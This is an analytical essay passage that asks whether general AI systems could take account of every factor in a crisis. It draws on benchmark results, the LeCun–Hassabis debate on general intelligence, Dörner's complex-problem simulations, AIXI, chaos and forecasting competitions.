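Suppose an engineer has time to inspect two of three pipes for a leak. Each pipe either leaks or doesn't, so there are eight cases. Program A always chooses pipes 1 and 2. Program B chooses pipe 1 and then, if it doesn't leak, pipe 3. Each program finds a leak in six of the eight cases, as the theorem requires. Now suppose pipes 1 and 2 came from the same batch, so either both leak or neither does, which leaves four cases. Program A finds a leak in two of them and program B in three.

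Real problems have patterns, but the theorem gives equal weight to every possible function, and nearly all of those are patternless. If weather had no patterns, you couldn't use the temperature in one town to predict the temperature in the next. GraphCast can learn from old records because neighbouring towns have similar weather and the same physics applies everywhere. A general system only has to be good at the kinds of problem that this world produces, which the theorem doesn't rule out. The theorem also doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones.

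The theorem doesn't favour specialists either. Averaged over all functions, a specialist searches no better than a program that picks options at random. It beats random search on its own task because it fits that task's patterns, and a generalist can do the same on many tasks by fitting patterns the tasks share.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This argument is separate from the theorem, and it works only if effort spent on one task does little for the others. They accept that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, though it can do harm when the tasks compete for the same capacity. A crisis also involves a limited number of tasks, perhaps dozens or hundreds.

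Their more modest claim is easier to defend. They expect that a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will not predict structures as well as a specialist system unless it contains specialised parts. Some large models already have such parts and send each input to a few of them. These models are general to their users but partly specialised inside, so evidence that specialisation works is not necessarily evidence against general systems.

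### A generalist and a specialist on ten tasks

How much a specialist's advantage matters depends on how one combines the scores from different tasks. Suppose a crisis response has ten tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. A generalist scores 0.6 on every task. A specialist scores 0.95 on one task and 0.1 on the other nine, so its average is (0.95 + 9 × 0.1) ÷ 10 = 0.185. The table also includes a team of ten such specialists, one for each task, with a coordinator who makes no mistakes.

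| | Average | The specialist's own task | Weakest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One specialist | 0.185 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Ten specialists | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Averaging scores across tasks makes sense if strength in one task makes up for weakness in another, as in most school exams. Looking only at the specialist's own task makes sense if that task is delaying all the others. For example, if the only obstacle to a vaccine is working out the shape of a viral protein, the people in charge should use the best protein model they can find, regardless of how well it does other tasks.

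For most crises, the weakest task is the better guide because the tasks depend on one another. Even a well-designed vaccine protects nobody if it spoils on the way to the clinic. Judged by their weakest tasks, the generalist scores 0.6 and the single specialist scores 0.1. The exception is when the response works only if every task meets a minimum standard. If that standard is 0.7, the generalist fails all ten tasks.

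But nobody would ask one specialist to run a whole crisis response, so it is fairer to compare the generalist with the team of specialists. The team scores higher under every rule. Even if poor coordination lowered its score on each task by a third, it would still get about 0.63. Breadth alone is therefore a weak argument for general AI over a collection of narrow systems, unless the generalist is nearly as good as the specialists or coordination problems greatly reduce the team's performance.

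The generalist does better if an unforeseen eleventh task appears. Suppose the ten specialists score 0.1 on it, while the generalist learns it in time and reaches 0.6. The team still has the higher average, about 0.87, but its lowest score is now 0.1. If people can't do the eleventh task themselves, the generalist is the better choice. This makes the ability to learn new tasks the most important of the three properties for premise 2.

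### The breadth of frontier models

The leading models of late 2026 are broad by ordinary standards. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI tested its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on law, finance, consulting, design and programming. In a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, so it got more than a third of them wrong at least once. Those errors matter if the weakest task decides the outcome. Most of these figures come from OpenAI.

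Specialized models can still beat general ones by a wide margin. Partly (2026), a company that makes AI for car repair, reports that its model identified the exact variant of 19 in every 20 cars, while the best general model, Claude Fable 5.2, identified four in 20. The gap was smaller for finding the right part, where Partly's model scored 75 percent and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63 percent. The company designed and ran the comparison itself. It gave the general models a vehicle's identification number and the open web, whereas its own model uses licensed data from more than 50 makes of car, so a general model with access to the same data might close part of the gap.

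### How much they can take in

Frontier models can read a great deal at once, but GraphCast takes in far more raw data, about 471 million numbers for each step of its forecast. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly ranking of models, lists a limit of about a million tokens (words or parts of words) for most of the top models. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, can read roughly 1,500 pages.

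Tokens and temperature readings are not really comparable, however, because GraphCast's numbers all describe the atmosphere, while 1,500 pages of text could cover hospital beds, harvests, bus timetables and local politics. A language model can therefore take into account factors that nobody thought to include when it was built. It may not weigh them all well, since it can process a page without using the most important sentence.

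### Learning new tasks

The most relevant test of learning is ARC-AGI-3, which comes from ARC Prize, an organisation that Chollet co-founded. It consists of simple visual games without instructions, and the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 that the organisers keep for their own evaluations, and 55 for competitions. Each game is a series of levels, and later levels count for more.

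The scoring follows Chollet's idea of efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the organisers divide the human baseline number of actions for a level by the number the system needs, then square the result. If a typical person takes 20 actions and the system takes 40, it earns (20 ÷ 40)² = 25 percent for that level.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. By late November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent. But the October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash got only 5.81 percent, even though it got 94.5 percent on the original ARC test, where the puzzles do not respond to the player.

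Part of the rise comes from the software around the models, known as a harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2, scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter.

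TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had credited much the same two features with tripling an earlier model's results. ARC Prize's November table doesn't give the harness for each score, but it lists GPT-6 at 99.95 percent, so the near-perfect scores probably depend on similar memory arrangements.

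This makes the rise harder to interpret, but it doesn't make it illusory. A government using such a model in a crisis would keep its memory switched on, and human players also remember what they have tried. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI. However, Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game over 55 games, compared with about $13 a game for human players.

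How far the result counts as learning in Chollet's sense depends on what the models already knew. The score counts only the actions a system takes within a game, and developers can train on the public games or imitations of them. *Schema* and similar work cannot establish how much of such training the companies did. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. If so, some of the improvement may come from reading the grids better, which would be less useful in an epidemic than learning rules better.

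The games also leave out much of what makes a crisis difficult. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. A failed experiment in an epidemic can kill people, whereas a player who presses the wrong button loses an action.

There are also signs that fast learning in short games doesn't carry over to long tasks. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports complaints that the model with the 100 percent score stops during long tasks to ask odd questions, gives answers that are hard to interpret, and repeats steps in loops. It scored 53 on an independent index of programming ability, the same as its predecessor. The complaints are anecdotal, but a system responding to a crisis would have to keep working for months, however quickly it learned each new part of the task.

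## Whether general intelligence has to be human-like

Under Premise 2, human thinking is also the model for a general system, which could mean three things. A system is human-level at a task if its results are as good as a competent person's. It is human-like if it gets those results by processes similar to a person's, and human-range if it can do the same set of tasks as people.

A system can be skilled, general or human-like without having the other two properties. AlphaZero plays chess far above human level, but it can't write a letter. In a 1988 study, the psychologist Dietrich Dörner and a colleague asked 54 students to control the temperature of a simulated cold store by turning a wheel. They also wrote a program whose behaviour, according to Funke's *Solving Complex Problems*, was almost indistinguishable from the students'. The program was human-like, but it could do only one task,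 and only a fifth of the students had done that task successfully.

Defenders of general AI rely on different properties of intelligence at different steps of their argument. When they point to the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, they need only the range of things people can do. Hassabis's target for builders covers both range and level. In his conversation with Manyika, he defines AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has", and he expects it to show them consistently. He suggests testing a system by training it only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system could pass this test by any method, so even this demanding definition doesn't require human-like processes. Premise 3 requires the system to take account of all the relevant factors, so matching people in range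 and level is enough only if people can do that themselves.

Whether a plan for delivering vaccines works does not depend on whether its author really thinks. That holds even if results cannot settle whether a machine is intelligent, as some philosophers suspect. In 2026, four researchers argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Patrick Lin, commenting on the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, wrote that on a quick look their case seemed to depend on judging minds by behaviour.

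A more practical reason to care about processes is that they affect where a system fails. Hassabis complains that models able to solve Olympiad mathematics can still fail at elementary problems if someone words the question slightly differently, which wouldn't happen to a human mathematician. Newer models may do this less. A minister who has seen a human adviser handle hard questions can usually trust the adviser with easy ones, but it is still risky to assume the same of a machine that works differently.

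### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence is "complete BS". Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes his argument that people seem general to themselves because they can only consider problems they can imagine. His main example was chess, where players have to look ahead through a branching tree of moves and replies but don't have enough memory to search much of it. With 30 possible moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead already means 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play.

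Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, is the ability to do well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean a design that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks the brain approximates a Turing machine, an imaginary computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step calculation. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

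Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in a 2026 paper that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they doubt, people have finite time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Suppose, for example, that ten yes-or-no facts about a town determine whether an epidemic spreads there. The facts can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and each combination could lead to spread or not, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

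No computer could work through that many rules either, so the size of the space doesn't show that people are more specialised than a machine would be. It matters more whether people can handle the problems that crises pose. Goldfeder and colleagues argue more convincingly that evolution fitted human abilities to survival in the physical world. They cite Moravec's paradox, that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the other way around. Our ancestors never had to follow an epidemic through a modern economy, so evolution may not have equipped us to do it well.

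Hassabis's point about Turing machines is also much weaker when there is a deadline. In principle, a person with enough paper could calculate a GraphCast forecast by hand, but just reading the numbers in a single snapshot of the atmosphere, at one per second, would take seven and a half years. Hassabis can reply that people built GraphCast, since he counts the ability to design tools as part of the brain's potential to learn almost anything. If so, human generality consists largely of making and mastering specialised things, which is close to what his opponents call specialised adaptation.

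### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do its tasks or only be able to learn them. They also sort them by which tasks count: everything, everything important, everything people can do, or only the important things people can do. They reject Hassabis's definition as inconsistent, arguing that a system limited to human cognitive tasks isn't really general.

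Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is a proposed alternative to AGI. It describes a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" that can also adapt to useful tasks people can't do. Under this proposal, the system would be measured by how quickly it learns rather than by comparison with human performance.

A system that met this definition could learn tasks across most domains, so it would be general in the usual sense. The disagreement is therefore partly about terminology. A commenter on LessWrong's *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* noticed that LeCun denies there is such a thing as AGI but expects machines eventually to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. In January 2026 Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026), though by May he thought it possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's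 Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*.

Hassabis has no doubt that today's foundation models, the large models behind current chatbots, will form the backbone of any AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues instead prefer systems that learn a model of the world and use it to simulate the results of actions. They think language models are unreliable over long tasks because they produce text one piece at a time and errors accumulate. In LeCun's version of this argument, if each step has a chance e of going wrong, the chance of getting n steps right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent, a plan of 100 steps succeeds only 37 percent of the time. But this assumes that the system never notices and corrects a mistake, and a person with the same error rate who never checked their work would do just as badly.

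Goldfeder and colleagues' definition, like Chollet's, suits crises, which leave little time for learning. But they leave open which tasks are useful enough to count, mentioning economic value and agreement within society as possible criteria. During an epidemic, people disagree about which tasks are useful. For high-stakes work, Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend that developers build the best specialists they can and engineer the coordination between them where needed. The coordinator would still have to know which measures interact.

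Neither side thinks that a machine has to work the way a brain does. Defenders of general AI can give up that part of premise 2 without weakening their case much, because the brain is no longer their only evidence that broad competence is possible. The frontier models of 2026 are also broadly competent, and engineers did not need a complete theory of human thought to build them, as Good had expected.

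### People in charge of a simulated town

People are often bad at managing systems with many interacting variables, which is another weakness of the human model. Psychologists have studied this with computer simulations since the 1970s. In the best-known simulation, each participant acted as mayor of Lohhausen, a fictional small town. The program had more than 2,000 variables, and Dörner and Funke (2017) report in *Complex Problem Solving* that it compressed ten years of the town's life into ten hours.

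Dörner's (1983) lecture *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* ("Thinking and Acting in Uncertainty and Complexity") describes an experiment in which participants acted as mayor in a computer simulation. The experimenters first told them about a mixture of important and trivial problems: many young people had no work, the swimming pool needed new tiles, and transport links to the surrounding area were poor. Participants could ask anything and order any measure they could think of, rather than choosing from a list. The experimenters entered each decision into the computer, which calculated its effects, and the participants then dealt with the results. The experimenters also recorded what participants said to analyse how their thinking developed.

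Dörner compared the most and least successful mayors and found that the unsuccessful ones often had no precise goal. A mayor who aims only to make a town "more liveable" still has to work out what to do first. The unsuccessful mayors behaved like a repair service, working on the most conspicuous fault until a more conspicuous one appeared. They jumped from one subject to another or buried themselves in details. They also made fewer decisions, and those decisions had little to do with one another.

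The successful mayors were more consistent and backed up their main decisions with related ones. If they were building houses, for instance, they also arranged the finance. As the sessions went on, they asked fewer but more detailed questions than the other mayors. They were more likely to stop and examine their own methods, and they tended to repeat the answers they received, as if to make sure they had understood them.

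Comparing only the best and worst players makes the differences seem larger than they are across the whole group. It is also hard to tell cause from effect, since a mayor may jump between subjects because the town is falling apart.

Some participants in Dörner's simulations reacted to failure with aggression or flight. One response to falling factory production was to threaten workers with execution for sabotage. Others developed headaches, missed appointments or handed insoluble problems to someone else. Dörner and Funke describe a general "emergency reaction" in which people under the pressure of complexity reflect less, act faster and take more risks.

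Funke describes a more encouraging result from a simulated epidemic, in which students ran the health authority of a small town. One group believed the disease was influenza and the other smallpox, although the simulation used the same equations for both. The smallpox group was more distressed, but it worked harder, recognised effective measures more readily and got better results. Fear does not always make people worse at managing a crisis, at least in a simulation.

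### Intelligence tests and complicated systems

Dörner concluded that neither intelligence nor previous education explained why some people did better in Lohhausen. According to Dörner and Funke, success was predicted by the ability to stay calm and to switch easily between analysing details and looking at the whole. If that were generally true, it would count against the case for general AI, since a more intelligent system might be no better at running a town.

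Later research weakened this conclusion. In one study that Funke reviews, 70 students managed a simulated tailor's shop with 24 variables, buying cloth, hiring workers and selling shirts. Some of them saw a diagram of how the variables affected one another. Intelligence was significantly related to success only among those who had the diagram. Perhaps intelligence helps people use connections they have been shown more than it helps them discover those connections.

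*The Impact of Symmetry* attributes the low early correlations to flaws in the simulations' design and to unreliable scores, which make measured correlations weaker than the true ones. Suppose the true correlation between intelligence and skill is 0.5, but only 30 percent of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between players and the rest is luck. Then even a perfect intelligence test would correlate with the scores at only 0.5 × √0.3, or about 0.27.

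*Complex Problem Solving and Intelligence*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Matthias Stadler and colleagues, found a moderate correlation between intelligence and performance on complex problems. A moderate correlation leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained. If it were 0.4, for example, differences in intelligence would account for 0.4², or 16 percent, of the variation.

However, the newer simulations are not entirely comparable with Lohhausen. Many are much simpler and ask people to work out how an unfamiliar ticket machine or music player behaves. Dörner and Funke object that these exercises no longer test what made the original problems complex, such as hidden variables and conflicting goals. If the simulations have become more like intelligence tests, their scores should correlate more closely with intelligence. All these correlations come from comparing people with other people,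 so they are weak evidence about a machine that doesn't share the limits of human memory.

### Delay and accumulation

Delay seems to cause people more trouble than the size of the system. In a forest-fire simulation that Funke describes, giving the fire chief more units to command made little or no difference to performance as long as their total efficiency stayed the same. But even a minimal delay in feedback had disastrous effects. The students in the cold store had a similar problem. If someone turns the wheel, sees no change and turns it further, both changes take effect later, by which time the food may be too cold. Participants in another experiment treated curved growth as linear, which is dangerous in the first weeks of an epidemic.

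People also misjudge how things accumulate. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (2007), John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney asked graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to sketch the emissions and removals that would make the amount of carbon dioxide in the air rise and then level off. Most believed the amount could level off while emissions stayed above the rate at which oceans and plants remove the gas.

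This is impossible for the same reason that a bath keeps filling if water enters faster than it drains. Suppose people emit 10 units a year and nature removes 5. The amount in the air then grows by 5 a year. If emissions fall to 8 and removals stay at 5, it still grows by 3. It stops growing only when emissions equal removals. Someone who misses this will think that a small or late cut is enough. These students were highly educated, and the system had one quantity and two flows, compared with Lohhausen's 2,000 variables.

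Harm that accumulates slowly can look like success for years. Dörner (1990) illustrates this with a simulation of semi-nomadic cattle herders in the Moro region of Burkina Faso. A development project sank deep wells and controlled the tsetse fly, which infects cattle with sleeping sickness. The herds grew sharply, and after ten simulated years the herders were considerably better off. But because these measures worked, there were eventually more cattle than the region could support.

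### Combining human and machine strengths

People are still a good model for some of the work. They can decide what a response should protect, although Dörner's mayors often did this badly. They have common sense about how others will behave. They can also notice a kind of problem nobody has shown them, as Searchinger's team did when it asked where the missing grain would grow.

A system that closely resembled people would share their difficulty with delays and large numbers of variables. The cold-store program behaved almost exactly like the people it was modelled on, most of whom failed. The more closely a system resembles people, the less reason there is to expect it to do what they can't. This is a problem for anyone who uses the human mind as the pattern for a general system in premise 2 and then expects that system to take everything into account in premise 3.

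A general system need not copy people's weaknesses along with their breadth. It could have a much larger working memory and run simulations whenever it has to track delayed effects or quantities that build up over time. Hassabis's definition sets a minimum level of ability but no maximum. Goldfeder and colleagues also want machines that are strong where people are weak, for instance at statistics with many variables, but they would use specialised systems for this.

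This reply is reasonable, and the leading models already combine wide knowledge with the ability to use other programs. It is less clear whether they avoid human errors, because they learn largely from what people have written, which may include many confident mistakes about bathtubs and emissions. Researchers could test this by having the models act as mayor of the simulated town of Lohhausen and checking whether they keep to their goals for ten simulated years.

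People using computers can also combine the same strengths. A spreadsheet can add up emissions and removals correctly without being a general system. In the tailor's shop, intelligence began to matter when participants could see a diagram of the connections, so a narrow program that drew such diagrams might improve a human government a good deal. But someone would have to know which connections to draw. In the Moro simulation, a program that predicted only how much water the wells would supply would not have warned anybody about the grass.

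A general system would be most valuable if it could notice such gaps itself. Hassabis considers asking the right question the hardest part of science, and in early 2026 he thought AI systems could not yet do it as well as human experts. Later results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence that models can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game, but the test's organisers chose the game.

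## Whether any system can take account of every factor and outcome

A general system that avoided the trouble humans have with delays would still have to know which factors matter in a crisis and what the outcomes will be. Premise 3 is that it could. But there may be too many possibilities to check, or no way to tell which ones are important. Small errors can also grow until a forecast is useless, and sometimes nobody has the necessary information. Faster computers can check more possibilities, but they can't supply facts that don't exist yet.

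### Too many combinations

If a crisis has 30 factors and each is either present or absent, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second would finish in about a second. With 300 factors there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations, and the same computer would need about 10⁸¹ seconds, while the universe is roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Making the computer a million times faster would let it handle only 20 more factors in the same time, because each extra factor doubles the number of combinations. This growth is called combinatorial explosion.

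The number of possible decisions multiplies over time in the same way. A government choosing which of 20 measures to adopt has about a million possible plans. If it can revise its plan every week, it has 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of plans over ten weeks.

Marcus Hutter, who later devised the Υ measure of intelligence with Shane Legg, described an ideal agent in 2000 that takes every computable possibility into account. He called it AIXI. It begins with every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and it chooses the plan π that maximises

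Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) R(π, q)

where q is one of those programs, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and R(π, q) is the total reward the plan would earn if q were the true description of the world. AIXI takes the first step of the best plan, observes the result, discards any programs that predicted something else, and starts again.

Suppose only two programs fit the data on an outbreak. In a 10-bit program the infection fades in summer, and in a 12-bit program it persists. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so AIXI treats the chances as 80 and 20 percent. Stockpiling medicine earns 50 points if the infection fades and 90 if it persists, while doing nothing earns 70 if it fades and 0 if it persists. On average, stockpiling earns 58 points and doing nothing earns 56, so AIXI stockpiles even though the infection will probably fade.

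Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to run every program to find out which ones fit its observations. Some programs never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify those in advance. Hutter also designed a limited version that considers only programs up to length l and gives each one t steps. It needs about t × 2^l steps for each decision, which is at least 10⁹⁰ steps when l is 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text.

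Even unlimited computing power wouldn't guarantee good decisions. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI expect disaster whenever it departs from some arbitrary routine. AIXI then never departs from the routine, so it never gets the evidence that would correct this expectation.

### Working out which factors matter

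Most possible factors make no difference to a decision, so a system that could recognise the important ones wouldn't need to check every combination. Recognising them is difficult, as John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found in 1969 when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. They had to write down both what each action changed and what it left unchanged. For instance, they needed a rule that someone who owns a telephone still owns it after looking up a number. With 20 actions and 500 facts, there could be 10,000 such rules. They called this the frame problem.

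Logicians have since found compact ways to write that nothing changes unless a rule specifies the change. Philosophers also use the name "frame problem" for the broader problem of how a thinker knows what is relevant without first examining everything. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon and comes out too. Its designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while it is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They teach a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, but the bomb goes off while it is still listing thousands of things to ignore.

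Dennett's story is a weaker objection to current language models than to the logical programs of 1984. A model trained on a lot of text about bombs and wagons will probably identify the danger without listing any facts about the walls. But it learned from past cases what tends to matter, and in a crisis a normally trivial fact, such as who looks after a nurse's children, can be decisive.

The American statistician Leonard Savage found a similar difficulty in decision theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he wrote that nobody could plan even a picnic by considering every possible state of the world and every possible policy for the rest of their life. People instead reason about a "small world", a simplified model that groups many detailed situations together. For example, the label "severe epidemic" might cover an epidemic in a town where grandparents look after the children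 and one in a town where they don't. In the detailed "grand world", the best policy could differ between the two towns.

Savage's theory covers how to choose within a small world. He admitted that he couldn't state criteria for selecting the small world itself, and thought this might depend on judgment and experience. The early ethanol models were small worlds that left out land use, so analysts could have calculated perfectly within them and still recommended the wrong fuel.

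### How far ahead anyone can see

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If they double every two days, an initial error e reaches the largest tolerable error E after

T = 2 × log₂(E/e) days

Making the data ten times more accurate adds 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 days, to the forecast, and making them a hundred times more accurate adds 13.3 days. An extra month requires data about 33,000 times more accurate, and an extra year about 10⁵⁵ times. Intelligence can help a system make better use of measurements, but past a certain point this extends the forecast very little.

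The limit may be stricter for the weather. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small movements of air grow faster than errors in large ones. If so, each improvement in the data extends a detailed forecast by less than the one before, and no amount of accuracy can extend it much beyond a few weeks. Machine-learning weather models are subject to the same limit.

Averages are often easier to predict than individual events. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Much of climate policy can rely on averages alone, but someone evacuating a city before a flood needs to know which day the flood will come.

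Epidemics are hard to forecast because a small difference in growth rate leads to a large difference in case numbers. Cases that double every three days multiply by 1,024 in 30 days, while cases that double every four days multiply by only 181. In the first week of an outbreak, even a very clever analyst may be unable to tell from the data which rate is correct.

### Information that nobody has collected

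In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner can have all the knowledge needed to run an economy. That knowledge is scattered among people who know their own circumstances, such as the shipper who knows which vessel is sailing half empty. Hayek thought prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, and most of them don't need to know why it is scarce.

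Hayek's argument concerns access to information, so it applies to a superintelligence as much as to a ministry. The argument is weaker than it was in 1945, because phones and sensors now record much of what only people on the spot, such as shippers, used to know. A general system could also interview a million people at once, which no ministry can do. But some of them would lie, and many couldn't say how they would behave in a situation they have never faced.

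A forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose 60 percent of a town would catch an infection if nobody issued a warning, and each percentage point in a published forecast prevents half a point of infection by making people more careful. If the health office publishes 60 percent, only 30 percent fall ill. An accurate forecast would be 40 percent, because 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that an accurate public forecast exists as long as people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast.

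People's reactions don't always change smoothly as a forecast rises. Suppose that if the forecast is 30 percent or less, people ignore it and half the town falls ill. If it is higher, they stay at home and only 20 percent fall ill. No published forecast can then be right. The health office could still predict the outcome privately, but only if it knew how people would respond to whatever it announced.

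Accounting for every factor and outcome is harder when there is an opponent. In a nuclear confrontation, each side has a reason to do what the other hasn't predicted. If both sides use general systems, neither system can fully simulate the other, because the simulation would have to include the other's simulation of it, and so on without end.

### Searching only the plausible part

Hassabis has a good answer to the problem of large numbers. In his conversation with Manyika, he puts the number of positions in Go at about 10¹⁷⁰ and the number of shapes an average protein could take at about 10³⁰⁰. DeepMind's systems can handle both. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned which moves were plausible and searched only among those. AlphaFold narrowed down protein shapes in a similar way. Training does most of the calculation in advance and compresses it into a network that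 can quickly produce approximate but usable answers.

Hassabis suspects that most natural systems are learnable in this way, because things that have evolved and survived tend to have a stable structure. Structure can greatly reduce how much a system has to learn. If the losses in a crisis with 300 factors depend only on the separate factors and on pairs of them, then 1 + 300 + 44,850 = 45,151 numbers are enough to describe the losses for all 10⁹⁰ combinations. If each factor interacts with only three others, 751 numbers are enough.

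Finding the best combination can still be very hard. Hassabis concedes that for some problems a computer can probably check an answer quickly but can't find one in any practical amount of time. He also says that AlphaFold 3, which predicts how biological molecules interact, handles them in pairs. Interactions in a cell run in cascades, so he says modelling a whole cell will take something much better.

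A part of a crisis is likely to be learnable if it has happened many times before and its rules stay the same. Examples include the shape of a viral protein, tomorrow's wind, and the number of hospital beds a town needs in an ordinary winter. The spread of a new virus is partly learnable. It depends on contacts between people, like the spread of other viruses, but researchers have to measure how infectious the new virus is as cases come in.

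There is almost no data on decisions to use nuclear weapons, since two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war. There is plenty of data on public trust, but the way people respond keeps changing. For example, they will respond differently to a government's promise once it has broken an earlier one. AlphaGo could also play millions of practice games under the real rules of Go, whereas a simulated epidemic follows only the rules its designers thought of.

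### How well general models forecast world events

Forecasting tests show how well general models predict events that depend on both learnable and unlearnable factors. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that the systems tested use the same language models as other AI products and read the news much as human forecasters do, but faster and more widely.

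*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test that includes only questions nobody can answer yet, so a model can't have read the results. Epoch AI says the test has "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, and "market" questions, which come from prediction markets. The test uses Brier scores, which square the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 80 percent for an event that occurs scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25.

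In 2024 AI models did worse than superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 in October 2025 and the superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower scores are better. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often call for judgment about one-off events.

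The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters mostly worked alone, although they do better in teams, and rarely updated their forecasts. These are fair points, although Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' work. *Not So Fast* also asks whether the AI systems are forecasting or just repeating market prices, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* notes that the human score on market questions is based on only 57 questions.

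The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more recent comparison. Its Spring 2026 tournament included 99 questions, on subjects such as petrol prices and global temperatures, that both people and bots answered. Ten professional forecasters had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecasts with the combined forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on other questions.

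For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the outcome that occurred. If the professionals gave it 80 percent and the bots gave it 79, the bots score about −1.25. If the bots gave it 65.5 percent, they score about −20. The table combines the earlier results with those in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026), published in December.

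| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

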